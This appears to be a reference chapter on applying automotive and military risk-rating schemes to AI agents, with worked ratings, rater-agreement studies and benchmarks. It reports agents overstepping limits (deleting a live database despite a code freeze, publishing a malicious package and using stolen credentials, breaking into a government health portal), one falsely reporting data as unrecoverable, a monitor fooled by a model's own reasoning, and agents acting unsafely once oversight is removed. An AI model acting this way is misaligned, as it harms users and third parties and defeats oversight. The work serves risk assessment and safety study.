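The assessment ends at the first question for the agent with access to one folder, while the agent with access to the whole organisation reaches the second question and fails it. Each answer explicitly depends on the previous one, and the result is an instruction.

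The mathematical advantage is smaller than it seems, though, because anyone can redraw the ASIL table as a tree with 36 endings that gives the same levels. The tree discussed here is shorter because it leaves out exposure and treats every serious outcome alike. Choosing its questions and their order also takes as much judgment as designing a severity scale.

### Pairing severity with control

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) takes another approach to software because it considers the probability of software failure difficult to determine at best and impossible to base on historical data. Analysts combine the severity of the possible accident with the software's degree of control to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. (The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).)

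| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no assured chance to detect and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: someone or something else completes the command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: people use its information in decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
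| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Severity in MIL-STD-882E covers financial loss as well as injury and environmental damage. A loss of $10 million or more is Catastrophic, and one under $100,000 is Negligible. Software criticality index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing. These indices don't correspond to the ASILs in ISO 26262. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (LaRue and Ruiz, 2025) finds no direct alignment between the two standards' risk levels.

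If developers leave the index 1 tasks unfinished, analysts must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. This approach suits language models because engineers can review the program that runs the model and the tools it calls, but nobody can read a trained model's behaviour line by line as they would ordinary code. An autonomous agent that could do catastrophic harm would arguably stay at High until a named person accepted the risk, which seems a reasonable default.

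Van Eikema Hommes warns that semi-autonomous software is not necessarily safer than autonomous software, since pilots sharing control with automation have lost track of what it was doing. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, even though a coding agent that asks permission could look semi-autonomous. The military method also leaves the factors dependent on each other. With the wider delete permission, severity might rise from Negligible to Catastrophic while control moves from category 2 to 1, which would change the index from 4 to 1.

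### Weighting the agent's tools

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a weighted formula for banks that run many agents. Managers rate an agent's potential impact $I$ from 1 to 10 and its autonomy $A$ from 1 to 5. Each tool has a weight of 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones.

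Adding the tool weights to $I \times A$ would let many harmless tools outweigh one dangerous one. In their simulated inventory, a document indexer has 60 read-only tools, low impact and no autonomy to speak of. The simple sum is 2 + 30 = 32, which is higher than the 30.5 it gives an agent that sends alerts when limits are breached. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore cap the tool total $T$ at 20 and give it less weight:

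$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

The maximum score is 38. Scores of 28.5 or more put an agent in Tier 1, the highest, and scores below 15.2 put it in Tier 3. The indexer now scores 1.2 + 8 = 9.2, well within Tier 3.

The cap fixes that case but leaves the tools' relative weights unchanged. Ten read-only tools still add as many points as one that can wire money abroad, and read-only tools can still raise the tier of an agent close to a boundary. For example, an agent with impact 7 and autonomy 3 starts at 12.6 points, so 14 read-only tools would lift it to 15.4 and into Tier 2.

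Approval has a larger effect. If a person must approve every action, $A$ is 1, and even an agent with the maximum impact and the maximum tool total scores only 6 + 8 = 14. That puts it in the lowest tier, however much damage it could do to the bank after one careless approval. Impact and autonomy also overlap, since the benchmark for an impact of 10 already includes a lack of human confirmation. Like the AIVSS formula, this one describes the agent, not a particular event. It could help a bank decide which agents to examine first, but it can't replace ratings of what those agents might do.

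### What each level should require

An ASIL tells engineers how rigorously to develop a design. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example of error handling in software. For ASIL C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, where the system keeps its essential functions after a fault. For ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy. A company that rents a language model has no comparable control over how the developer trained it, but the company can change the agent's permissions in an afternoon. A car manufacturer can't stop its cars from encountering pedestrians.

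When an agent's action is assigned a level, the operator should therefore first look for narrower permissions. This follows the military standard's order of preference for safety measures: eliminating the hazard by design, reducing the risk through design changes, adding engineered safeguards, installing warnings, and finally relying on procedures and training. The Department of Defense advises against using only procedures and training for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. Telling users to read each prompt carefully falls under procedures and training.

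The levels could require the following measures for any remaining risk. This scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that these measures are right for each level.

| Level | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| QM | Apply ordinary access control and logging |
| A | Also enforce a rate limit outside the agent |
| B | Also release changes in stages, first on a copy or a small share of cases |
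| C | Also require a second person's approval, with a measured catch rate, and test a restore that the rating did not count |
| D | Do not deploy; narrow the permissions and rate the event again |

A restore doesn't help when nobody can undo the harm, such as when an agent's message discloses a diagnosis. The operator would need to hold that message for review before the agent sends it.

The organisation-wide delete permission starts at ASIL D. An ordinary permission prompt doesn't lower the level, because people refuse so few dangerous commands. Moving the backups to where the agent can't access them could improve controllability to C2, which gives a sum of 9 and ASIL C. If the agent also receives the permission only for the 3% of runs that need it, exposure falls to E3 and the level to B. Limiting the permission to a single folder again lowers the level to A. The backup that improved controllability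 can't also count as the tested restore that level C requires, so an operator who stopped at C would need a second one.

A ban at D also gives people a strong reason to avoid that rating. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline automotive case from D to C can halve the development effort, and *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* describes how cost always pushes the industry towards lower ASILs. For an agent, the same one-step change would determine whether a project goes ahead. The team that wants to deploy the agent shouldn't be the only one deciding between C2 and C3.

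### Rating again after a change

A car's steering system changes little after it leaves the factory, so its ASIL remains valid for years, but an agent's rating can go out of date overnight. A new permission can alter all three ratings. A new tool or recipient extends the agent's reach, which affects severity and often controllability. A model update may leave severity unchanged but raise exposure, and the new model could make mistakes that reviewers find harder to spot.

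Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that the provider can change the model without any action by the company. Their inventory scans each agent's settings on a schedule and whenever someone edits them, recording the model version, tools, instructions and declared dependencies. It also checks with the provider for new versions. An agent without a current validation cannot run. The military standard has a slower process in which safety staff take part in approving changes, and a higher risk needs a new formal acceptance.

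It helps to separate an agent's rating from its permission to run at a given moment. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, the trading agent fails a test, and the inventory blocks the six agents that depend on its output directly or indirectly. One of the six, which only formats reports, is in the lowest tier. The other ten agents keep running, including three in the highest tier. The simulation shows that the blocking rule works as defined, but it does not show that the rule would prevent losses in a real bank. The dependency map also contains only agents, so it would miss a person such as the pharmacist who acts on a false stock figure.

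An operator could also rate each action just before it happens. Exposure would then no longer be a probability, because the dangerous situation either exists or doesn't. A program outside the agent could check how many files a command would delete, who has them open and when the last backup ran. It could let the agent delete 12 private files but hold a command to delete 5,000 shared files if the backup is 20 hours old. Only severity and controllability would still need judgment, and the file server could supply much of the evidence for judging them.

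False alarms are the main obstacle. Narayanan and Nagaraj also simulate a monitor that compares an agent's written reasoning with approved examples. When they set its threshold by a common but unsuitable method, it flagged about 90% of top-tier agents that were behaving normally. Better calibration removed the problem in the simulation. The researchers also send small deviations to a person and reserve quarantine for large or persistent ones. Someone still has to read the flags, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen 50 prompts.

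### Splitting a requirement between two checks

Meeting a high ASIL with one component can be very expensive, so ISO 26262 allows decomposition, in which engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant parts with lower levels. If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the parts must add up to the original level. A D requirement can become two B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and a QM. Krisper stresses that the parts must be independent and diverse, so that one cause can't disable both.

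An operator might try the same with an agent by having a second model approve its commands. The chance that a wrong command gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two checks each miss 10% of wrong commands and their misses are independent, 1% of wrong commands get past both. If the second check instead misses 60% of the commands that the first missed, 6% get past both.

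Two checks built on the same model could easily be closer to the second case, because whatever misleads one copy may mislead the other, and a planted instruction can reach both if they read the same text. Different prompts, or even models from different companies, might not help enough, because the companies may have trained them on much of the same material. Van Eikema Hommes notes that even for conventional software, independence can be very hard to verify early in development.

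Operators can measure how often the two checks miss the same error by giving both, for example, 1,000 commands known to be wrong. Two independent checks that each miss 100 would share about 10 misses. If they share 60, the operator shouldn't treat them as independent, and a decomposition into two B requirements would not be justified.

The split into D and QM is more promising for agents because it places the whole D requirement on the file server's access control and none on the model. Engineers can specify, review and test a rule that confines the agent's account to one folder, which they can't do to the same standard for the model's judgment. The access control then needs the care that a D requirement implies. If an administrator can widen the permission with one unreviewed edit, the event is only nominally at A.

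## Rating three documented incidents

Real incidents test the adapted ratings harder than invented examples do. In these three, one agent deleted a single customer's database, another published a harmful software package that anyone could install, and a third opened non-public files on a government server. The ratings use only what the operator knew, or could have checked, before anything went wrong. As before, the agent's own safeguards do not lower the ratings.

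### One customer's database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent several days building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent creates and runs applications from requests in plain language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Most of the detail comes from his posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

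If nobody had responded, the data would have been permanently lost. The severity is S2 because a small business could rebuild a list of executives and companies, but only with substantial effort. If the database had held the only record of customers' unpaid orders, S3 would be easy to defend. Exposure is E4 because the agent could write to the live data in every session, and anyone building an application changes its database on most working days. The code freeze doesn't lower either rating because it was only an instruction.

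Controllability depends on the rollback function. It was outside the agent, but Lemkin's information about it came from the same agent that had just deleted his data. The rollback was therefore not fully independent of the agent, because a user who believes a false report that the data are gone won't try to restore them. If a restore works in time in a share $r$ of cases, and a share $b$ of users believe the agent and give up, the share of losses averted is

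$$r\,(1 - b)$$

If the restore works 95% of the time and one user in ten gives up, users recover in 85.5% of cases, which is C3. The rating improves to C2 only if no more than about one user in twenty gives up. Without evidence for either number, an analyst should have chosen C3. The severity, exposure and controllability ratings add up to 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C.

The actual harm was much milder, since Lemkin lost working time but got his data back. The rating still isn't too high, because a more trusting customer with the same agent and backup could have lost all their data.

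In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. If the agent could then reach live data only during releases, and a customer made two releases a month, exposure would be E3 and the level would be B.

### A package that anyone could install

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported.

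The model published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic found the incident in late July, while reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs in response to the Hugging Face incident.

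Exposure is E4 because the agent had more access than intended, with an open route to the internet in every run of the test. A careful analyst who trusted the test's design would have chosen E0, because an isolated agent can't publish anything, and that rating would have ended the analysis. Checking the connection would have revealed the route. Anthropic accepts that validating every route beforehand could have helped to surface the problem. Earlier logs might have helped too. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports a fourth incident in a test built by the same partner, from January 2026, months before the other three.

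Exposure here covers only how often the models had a route to the internet, so it should not be calculated from the number of incidents. In its July review, Anthropic found that a model broke into a real system in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate would suggest E1, but it also depends on how often the models misused the route when they had one.

Severity depends on who installs the package, which neither Anthropic nor the model controlled. If $r$ systems install a package each hour and it stays public for $t$ hours, it reaches about $r \times t$ systems. An unrelated harmful release of the established package telnyx was first reported after 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantined 1 hour 57 minutes later, 3 hours 42 minutes in total (PyPI, 2026). In that time, a package would reach about 56 systems at 15 installations an hour, or 37,000 at 10,000 an hour, a rate chosen only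 for comparison.

Before the test, an analyst couldn't have known what the model would publish or who would install it. Stolen credentials can also lead to losses that a small company might not survive. The worst credible outcome is therefore rated S3, and the analyst should note beside the rating that the number of victims has no reliable upper limit.

PyPI's automatic removal belongs under severity, not controllability, because it worked without anyone reacting. For telnyx, reports from trusted people triggered the quarantine, so a similar removal there would count towards controllability. In either case, removal protects only people who haven't yet installed the package.

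Anthropic had much longer to intervene before publication. According to its later assessment, the model settled on its plan within its first 69 actions and published the package after about 1,400 of the run's 1,881 actions. The runs in these incidents took between 10 and 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, anyone watching would have had at least seven hours to stop the model. Nobody was watching live, so controllability is rated C3.

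Monitors are the obvious remedy, but some have the same weakness as Lemkin's position. When Anthropic later tested several on the records of these incidents, its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Another, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the package because the model had reasoned that the internet around it was simulated and the monitor accepted that claim. An analyst should give less credit to any check that relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

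Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic's model was different from Replit's, but the result supports giving no credit to a code freeze that exists only as an instruction.

S3, E4 and C3 sum to 10, which is ASIL D. Under the scheme proposed earlier, the test shouldn't have run until someone had closed the route to the internet.

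The harm that followed was less severe than an S3 rating implies. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to examine them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model got into that vendor's live database. S2 seems fair, although the rating depends on what the database held.

PyPI recommends dependency cooldowns, in which a developer's tools wait before installing a new release. A cooldown of a few days would protect an ordinary company from a package that disappears within the hour. It would not have protected these victims, because a scanner has to install new packages quickly to be useful.

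### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia.

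The task itself gave an analyst reason to expect a privacy risk, because organisations that publish health statistics may also hold the underlying patient records. An agent that can't find an answer in public sources may try non-public ones. The worst credible outcome is the disclosure of identifiable health information, which is S3.

Exposure depends on how often the agent gets a research task that it can't complete from public sources. A deployment that handles research every day will probably get such a task at least once a month but not every day, so the rating is E3. OpenAI could have counted these tasks in its logs, and a higher count would raise the rating to E4 and the level to D.

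Controllability depends mainly on how long everyone took to respond.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, sees the email | 84 |
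| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

The harm from reading the files was complete as soon as the agent opened them, so no response could have prevented it. The delay matters for harm that could follow. OpenAI told Services Australia in an email, quoted by Information Age, that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, which could help an intruder if they spread. The agency could make this material much less useful by fixing the weakness, but only once it knew about the breach.

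Suppose, for illustration, that each day there is a 1% chance that someone misuses the material. The chance that a response taking $T$ days comes before any misuse is then $0.99^T$.

| Response | Days | Chance of being in time | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 88 | 41% | C3 |
| OpenAI emails the agency on 12 August | 59 | 55% | C3 |
| OpenAI notices and emails on the day of the breach | 5 | 95% | C2 |

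The second and third rows assume the agency still takes five days to confirm the weakness. A C2 rating would require the whole response to take no more than about ten days.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* likewise reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by that delay. His criticism is fair, but OpenAI took longer to notice the breach (up to 54 days) than to report it. The agency had not noticed it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems failed to detect it.

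Although an analyst couldn't have predicted the 88 days, C3 was the reasonable rating beforehand, because OpenAI had no live check that would catch the breach and an outside agency couldn't be expected to notice one agent among its visitors. The ratings add up to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C.

The outcome again appears milder than the rating. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the portal contains non-sensitive statistics, and the evidence then available showed no wider compromise of the agency's network. The government did not believe that the agent had accessed personal information, though the investigation was continuing. OpenAI's own review found no evidence of access to patient records or credentials. On that evidence, the harm was S1. However, the agent had already tried to get into an organisation with non-public medical data, so the harm was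 mild partly because the portal was easier to enter.

### Comparing the ratings

The ratings in this table are this reference's own, and no company or government has endorsed them. The ASIL letters are only borrowed from the standard for cars.

| | Replit database | PyPI package | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2: a business loses data it can rebuild with effort | S3: strangers lose credentials, with no limit on how many | S3: identifiable health information leaks |
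| Exposure | E4: write access to live data in every session | E4: an open internet route in every run | E3: a research task with no public answer, at least monthly |
| Controllability | C3: the restore is untested and the agent may misreport it | C3: nobody is watching, and installation is immediate | C3: nobody is likely to notice quickly |
| Level | C | D | C |
| Most doubtful assumption | The restore won't reliably avert the loss | The isolation may not work | The agent may reach patient records |
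| Level if that assumption is wrong | B | None | A |
| Severity of the actual outcome | S1 | S2 | S1 |
| What CVSS could score | Nothing | The scanner's leak | The portal's flaw |

The exposure rating in the PyPI case is the most sensitive to an assumption. If an analyst believes that the test is isolated, the event drops from the highest level to none, however severe it might be. In the other two cases, changing the doubtful assumption lowers the level by one or two steps but doesn't remove it. A claim that a situation cannot arise therefore needs stronger evidence than other ratings do. For an isolated test, that means trying to reach the internet from inside it before each series of runs. An analyst who can't get that evidence should rate the event as though the isolation had failed.

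All three events are C3, so controllability doesn't help to rank them. This is partly a weakness of the scale, which puts Lemkin's working backup in the same class as a disclosure that nobody could reverse. It also reflects how, in each case, the people who could have limited the harm depended on information from the agent or its developer. Lemkin had the agent's false report, and Services Australia had an email sent 83 days late. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact about its three incidents hadn't detected anything either. An independent alert, such as a log that the affected organisation can see and the agent can't alter, might have helped in all three cases.

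### What CVSS could have scored

CVSS cannot rate the Replit case or the coding assistant's deletion of the designer's project folder, because neither involved a software vulnerability.

In the PyPI case, an analyst could score the security company's scanner, which exposed credentials while running an untrusted package. The scanner would be the vulnerable system, and the company's live database would be a subsequent system. The decision to publish the package has no score, because PyPI accepts uploads from anyone with an account and worked as intended. The open route to the internet also has no score, because the model didn't have to bypass anything to use it.

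CVSS fits the Medicare portal best. The flaw was on a public website, and the agent needed no account to use it. If an analyst assumes an attacker could take full control of the server but affect nothing beyond it, FIRST's formula gives 9.3 (Critical). If the analyst counts only limited reading and writing, like the agent's, the score is 6.9 (Medium). Since FIRST tells analysts to score the reasonable worst outcome, the higher score is probably closer to correct. Services Australia could have used the score to decide how urgently to fix the portal.

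But the score would have been the same whether OpenAI reported the breach in an hour or in three months, and whether the portal held spending totals or records that were less public, unless the agency added its own environmental ratings. The score also describes only the portal. An OpenAI analyst who wanted to know what a research agent might do could not have scored the flaw beforehand, because apparently nobody had found it yet.

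### Hindsight

Analysts who know how an incident ended can't easily ignore the outcome when they rate it. The mild outcomes make S3 look excessive for the Medicare portal, while the headlines about rogue agents make any lower rating look careless. Knowing the outcome also affects which event they choose to rate. Few people planning Anthropic's test would have listed "publishes a harmful package on PyPI" as a hazardous event. A broader entry, such as "acts on a system outside the test", would have been more realistic and covered all four of Anthropic's incidents.

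The three cases can't show that the ratings are accurate, since they were included only because something went wrong and someone found out. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This doesn't show that ASIL D is too cautious, because many of those runs had no open route to the internet and the level doesn't account for the agent's error rate. A fair test would also need events rated D that caused no harm and events rated QM that caused harm.

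The reported facts may also change. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It later withdrew that view, and now attributes Mythos 5's behaviour partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. This makes the model's conduct look worse, though the harm looks less severe now that all 15 systems have been found to belong to security vendors. Neither revision changes a rating based on the permissions and situation before the test.

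Further revisions are possible. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, and its November report on Anthropic covered a separate subject, the use of AI in the company's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Analysts can reduce hindsight bias by dividing the work between two people. One collects the permissions, configuration and logs from before the incident and removes anything that reveals the outcome. The other, who hasn't read about the case, rates the possible events and writes down the reasons before learning what happened. These three incidents were so widely reported that someone suitable for the second role may already be hard to find.

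## Whether different raters reach the same rating

Two analysts could read the same facts about the Replit agent and reach different levels. One who trusted the rollback function would choose C2 and get ASIL B, while one who doubted it would choose C3 and get ASIL C. Under the scheme proposed earlier, a second person has to approve the agent's actions at one of these levels but not the other. A rating that depends on who did it can't justify giving or refusing a permission. An auditor who repeats the analysis also can't tell a mistake from an ordinary difference of opinion, and a team that wants a lower level can keep asking analysts until it finds a lenient one.

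### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of events to which two raters give the same class. It can be high by chance. Suppose two raters each pick QM for 90% of events and ASIL A for the rest, at random. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of events. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 90% of the events, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

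The studies below also use four other measures:

- Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so S2 against S3 counts as a smaller disagreement than S1 against S3.
- Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance with any number of raters.
- Gwet's AC2 also corrects for chance, but a very common class affects it less.
- Macro-F1 compares a rater with reference answers. It scores each class on false alarms and missed cases, then averages the classes equally, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

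Partial credit is generous when every class matters. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and came within one level on 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, which forgive near misses more. But in ISO 26262, one class usually changes the ASIL by one step. If two analysts agreed on severity, exposure and controllability 60% of the time each, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three for only 0.6³ = 22% of events. (They would reach the same level somewhat more often, because opposite disagreements can cancel out.)

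### Safety engineers in a workshop

In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) had 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessments rate the same two hazardous events in four rounds. The vehicle was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel. The participants worked in three groups of four, and some changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers gave them rules for assigning severity and controllability classes based on facts such as speed and distance to the obstacle.

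| Round | Rules | ASILs when the pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | ASILs when the pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

Khastgir and colleagues see signs in the last round that rules can make ratings more reliable. The evidence is weak, because they had only three groups and two events, and participants who changed groups could have carried opinions with them. Even the unanimous A does not show full agreement, because one group's severity rating differed from the others'. ASIL A requires the three class numbers to add up to exactly 7, so that group must also have differed on exposure or controllability, in the opposite direction.

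The rules increased the variation in controllability for both events. To save time, the researchers had left out details such as the type of collision, and participants filled the gaps with their own assumptions. Some rules also look odd. When the pod was less than 6 metres and less than a second from an obstacle and could brake fairly hard, the class was C2 below 11 km/h but C1 between 11 and 16 km/h. The researchers had told participants not to question the rules but left them free to interpret them, which people are more likely to do when a rule seems to favour going faster.

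The researchers expected everyone to choose E4 for exposure, so they wrote no rules for it, but exposure ratings for the collision varied more than severity or controllability ratings. One group reported that experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently. Raters probably also disagree because ISO 26262 lets them base exposure on either frequency or duration, a choice that Krisper criticises as ambiguous. An agent with 60 production runs a week was E3 or E4 depending on the measure.

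### Language models rating the same hazards as engineers

An operator with hundreds of events to rate might want to use a language model as the second rater. *SAFARI*, the benchmark of automotive hazard analyses, tests how closely models reproduce engineers' ratings. It contains 3,000 anonymised cases from industrial projects, all about one malfunction, unrequested drive force. Two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The 90% figure counts exact matches and is not corrected for chance. The engineers were also reviewing existing analyses, and they would probably have agreed less if they had rated the cases from scratch.

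Nine models each rated the 1,000 test cases twice, once answering directly and once writing out their reasoning first, which gave 18 sets of results. Each model received three worked examples. For comparison, the researchers also applied simple rules that ignore most of the details.

| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Simple rules' macro-F1 | Sets of model results that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
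| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

Controllability was the hardest rating to reproduce. The simple rule for it depends only on whether the car has a driver and whether the other road user is at a safe distance. It can give only C0 or C2, but it still beat most of the models. GPT-5.5, which had the best macro-F1 for ASIL, matched the engineers' level in 41.5% of cases. Macro-F1 is lower than that partly because the models did badly on the rarer levels.

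The most dangerous mistake is to rate an ASIL A to C event QM. Writing out the reasoning first raised the share of these events that the nine models rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0%.

In one example, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h with a vulnerable road user crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated the event C1 and ASIL B, but a model rated it C3 and ASIL D. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the motorway, the driver would stop in about 24 metres. That supports the engineers' rating if the brakes can overcome the unwanted drive force. However, C1 also requires 99% of drivers to be able to stop in time.

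The engineers' ratings are a consensus, not a measurement of harm, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. But an operator could not use these models as a second rater, because the operator would learn nothing about the event from most of the disagreements. Newer models may do better, and the test covers only one kind of malfunction.

### Security analysts scoring vulnerabilities

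*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, who scored common types of vulnerability with version 3.1. They disagreed on Attack Vector, User Interaction (whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part) and Scope (whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component). The researchers focused on these metrics because they depend relatively little on context. Analysts may well disagree more about privileges and impact, which depend on how a company has installed the software.

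Raters also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. When 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% gave a different severity rating. If 68% is the share who changed at least one of four ratings, and the changes were independent, then about one rating in four changed, since 1 − 0.75⁴ is about 0.68.

Problems with the metrics explained errors better than a scorer's work experience or knowledge of the documentation did. Thirty per cent of the participants had never read the documentation. Although 85% called CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

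CVSS 4.0 replaced the disputed Scope metric with separate ratings for subsequent systems, but analysts still have to decide where one system ends and another begins, which confused the XWiki developer.

A study of version 4.0, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), found much better agreement among experts rating threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. After practising on two examples, eight experts from universities and industry rated 25 threats on the 11 CVSS base metrics and the ten AIVSS agent factors. All eight rated five of the threats, and four rated each of the other 20. The researchers then calculated the AIVSS scores and bands.

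Pairs of raters reached the same band 92.3% of the time. AC2 was 0.984, but alpha was 0.802, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.520 to 0.978, so agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. These figures cover only the final bands, and raters can disagree about several metrics and still reach the same band. Under OWASP's formula, if an agent's factors add up to 6 and there is no mitigation, a one-point disagreement about the CVSS score changes the AIVSS score by only about 0.4. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the formula's insensitivity, which is a weakness in other respects. The practice examples and precise threat descriptions probably also helped raters agree.

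Comparing two scoring systems does not show whether two raters using the same system would agree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found a kappa of 0.00 between CVSS and EPSS, but the two should differ because CVSS measures severity and EPSS predicts exploitation.

### Agents that recognise a risk and act anyway

An agent could also rate its own actions before taking them. This would take little extra work, since the agent would already have the exact details of each action. However, the rating would protect nobody if it didn't affect what the agent then did, so analysts need to know how well an agent's recognition of a risk predicts its behaviour.

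*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 items made from 157 records of agents using tools. Each item stops at a moment when the next action could do harm, and the model writes its next thought and action. For many items, the researchers changed one of six properties of the situation and kept the rest as similar as possible. All six resemble properties that an analyst considers when rating severity or controllability.

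| Property | Example of a lower and a higher risk | Rating it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | A scheduling error; leaked credentials | Severity |
| Scale | One recipient; all employees | Severity, through reach |
| Target susceptibility | A tech-savvy adult; a minor | Severity |
| System dependency | A personal draft; a company-wide email template | Severity, through reach |
| Oversight | A required confirmation; automatic execution | Controllability |
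| Reversibility | A file in the recycle bin; confidential information made public | Controllability, if people can undo the action in time |

Exposure has no counterpart, because every item puts the agent in the dangerous situation from the start.

When the researchers removed the chance to review an action beforehand, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases (52.3%) they had previously handled safely, though a careful agent would be more cautious when nobody could stop its action. When the researchers increased the scale of the action, models acted unsafely in 14 of 78 previously safe cases (17.9%).

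In one example, models at first did not send customers' personal data outside the company, but they did once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. Advance approval changes oversight, but an agent might also reasonably take it as permission, and asking an absent user for confirmation is little use. Some of the 52.3% may therefore reflect obedience rather than indifference to the missing safeguard. The practical result for an operator is similar. An agent that behaves well under supervision may not behave well alone, so tests with a reviewer present shouldn't count as evidence about unsupervised runs.

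Models acted more safely when their written reasoning identified the risk, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, still acted unsafely about half the time when it explicitly predicted the harm. The leading models did much better overall, acting unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where they could complete the task safely and in 27% to 40% of cases where they could not.

Human reviewers also agreed less about an agent's awareness of risk than about its actions, with an alpha of 0.512 on how far the reasoning recognised the risk and 0.759 on whether an action was safe. Shang and colleagues therefore base their main claims on the actions, and an auditor should do the same.

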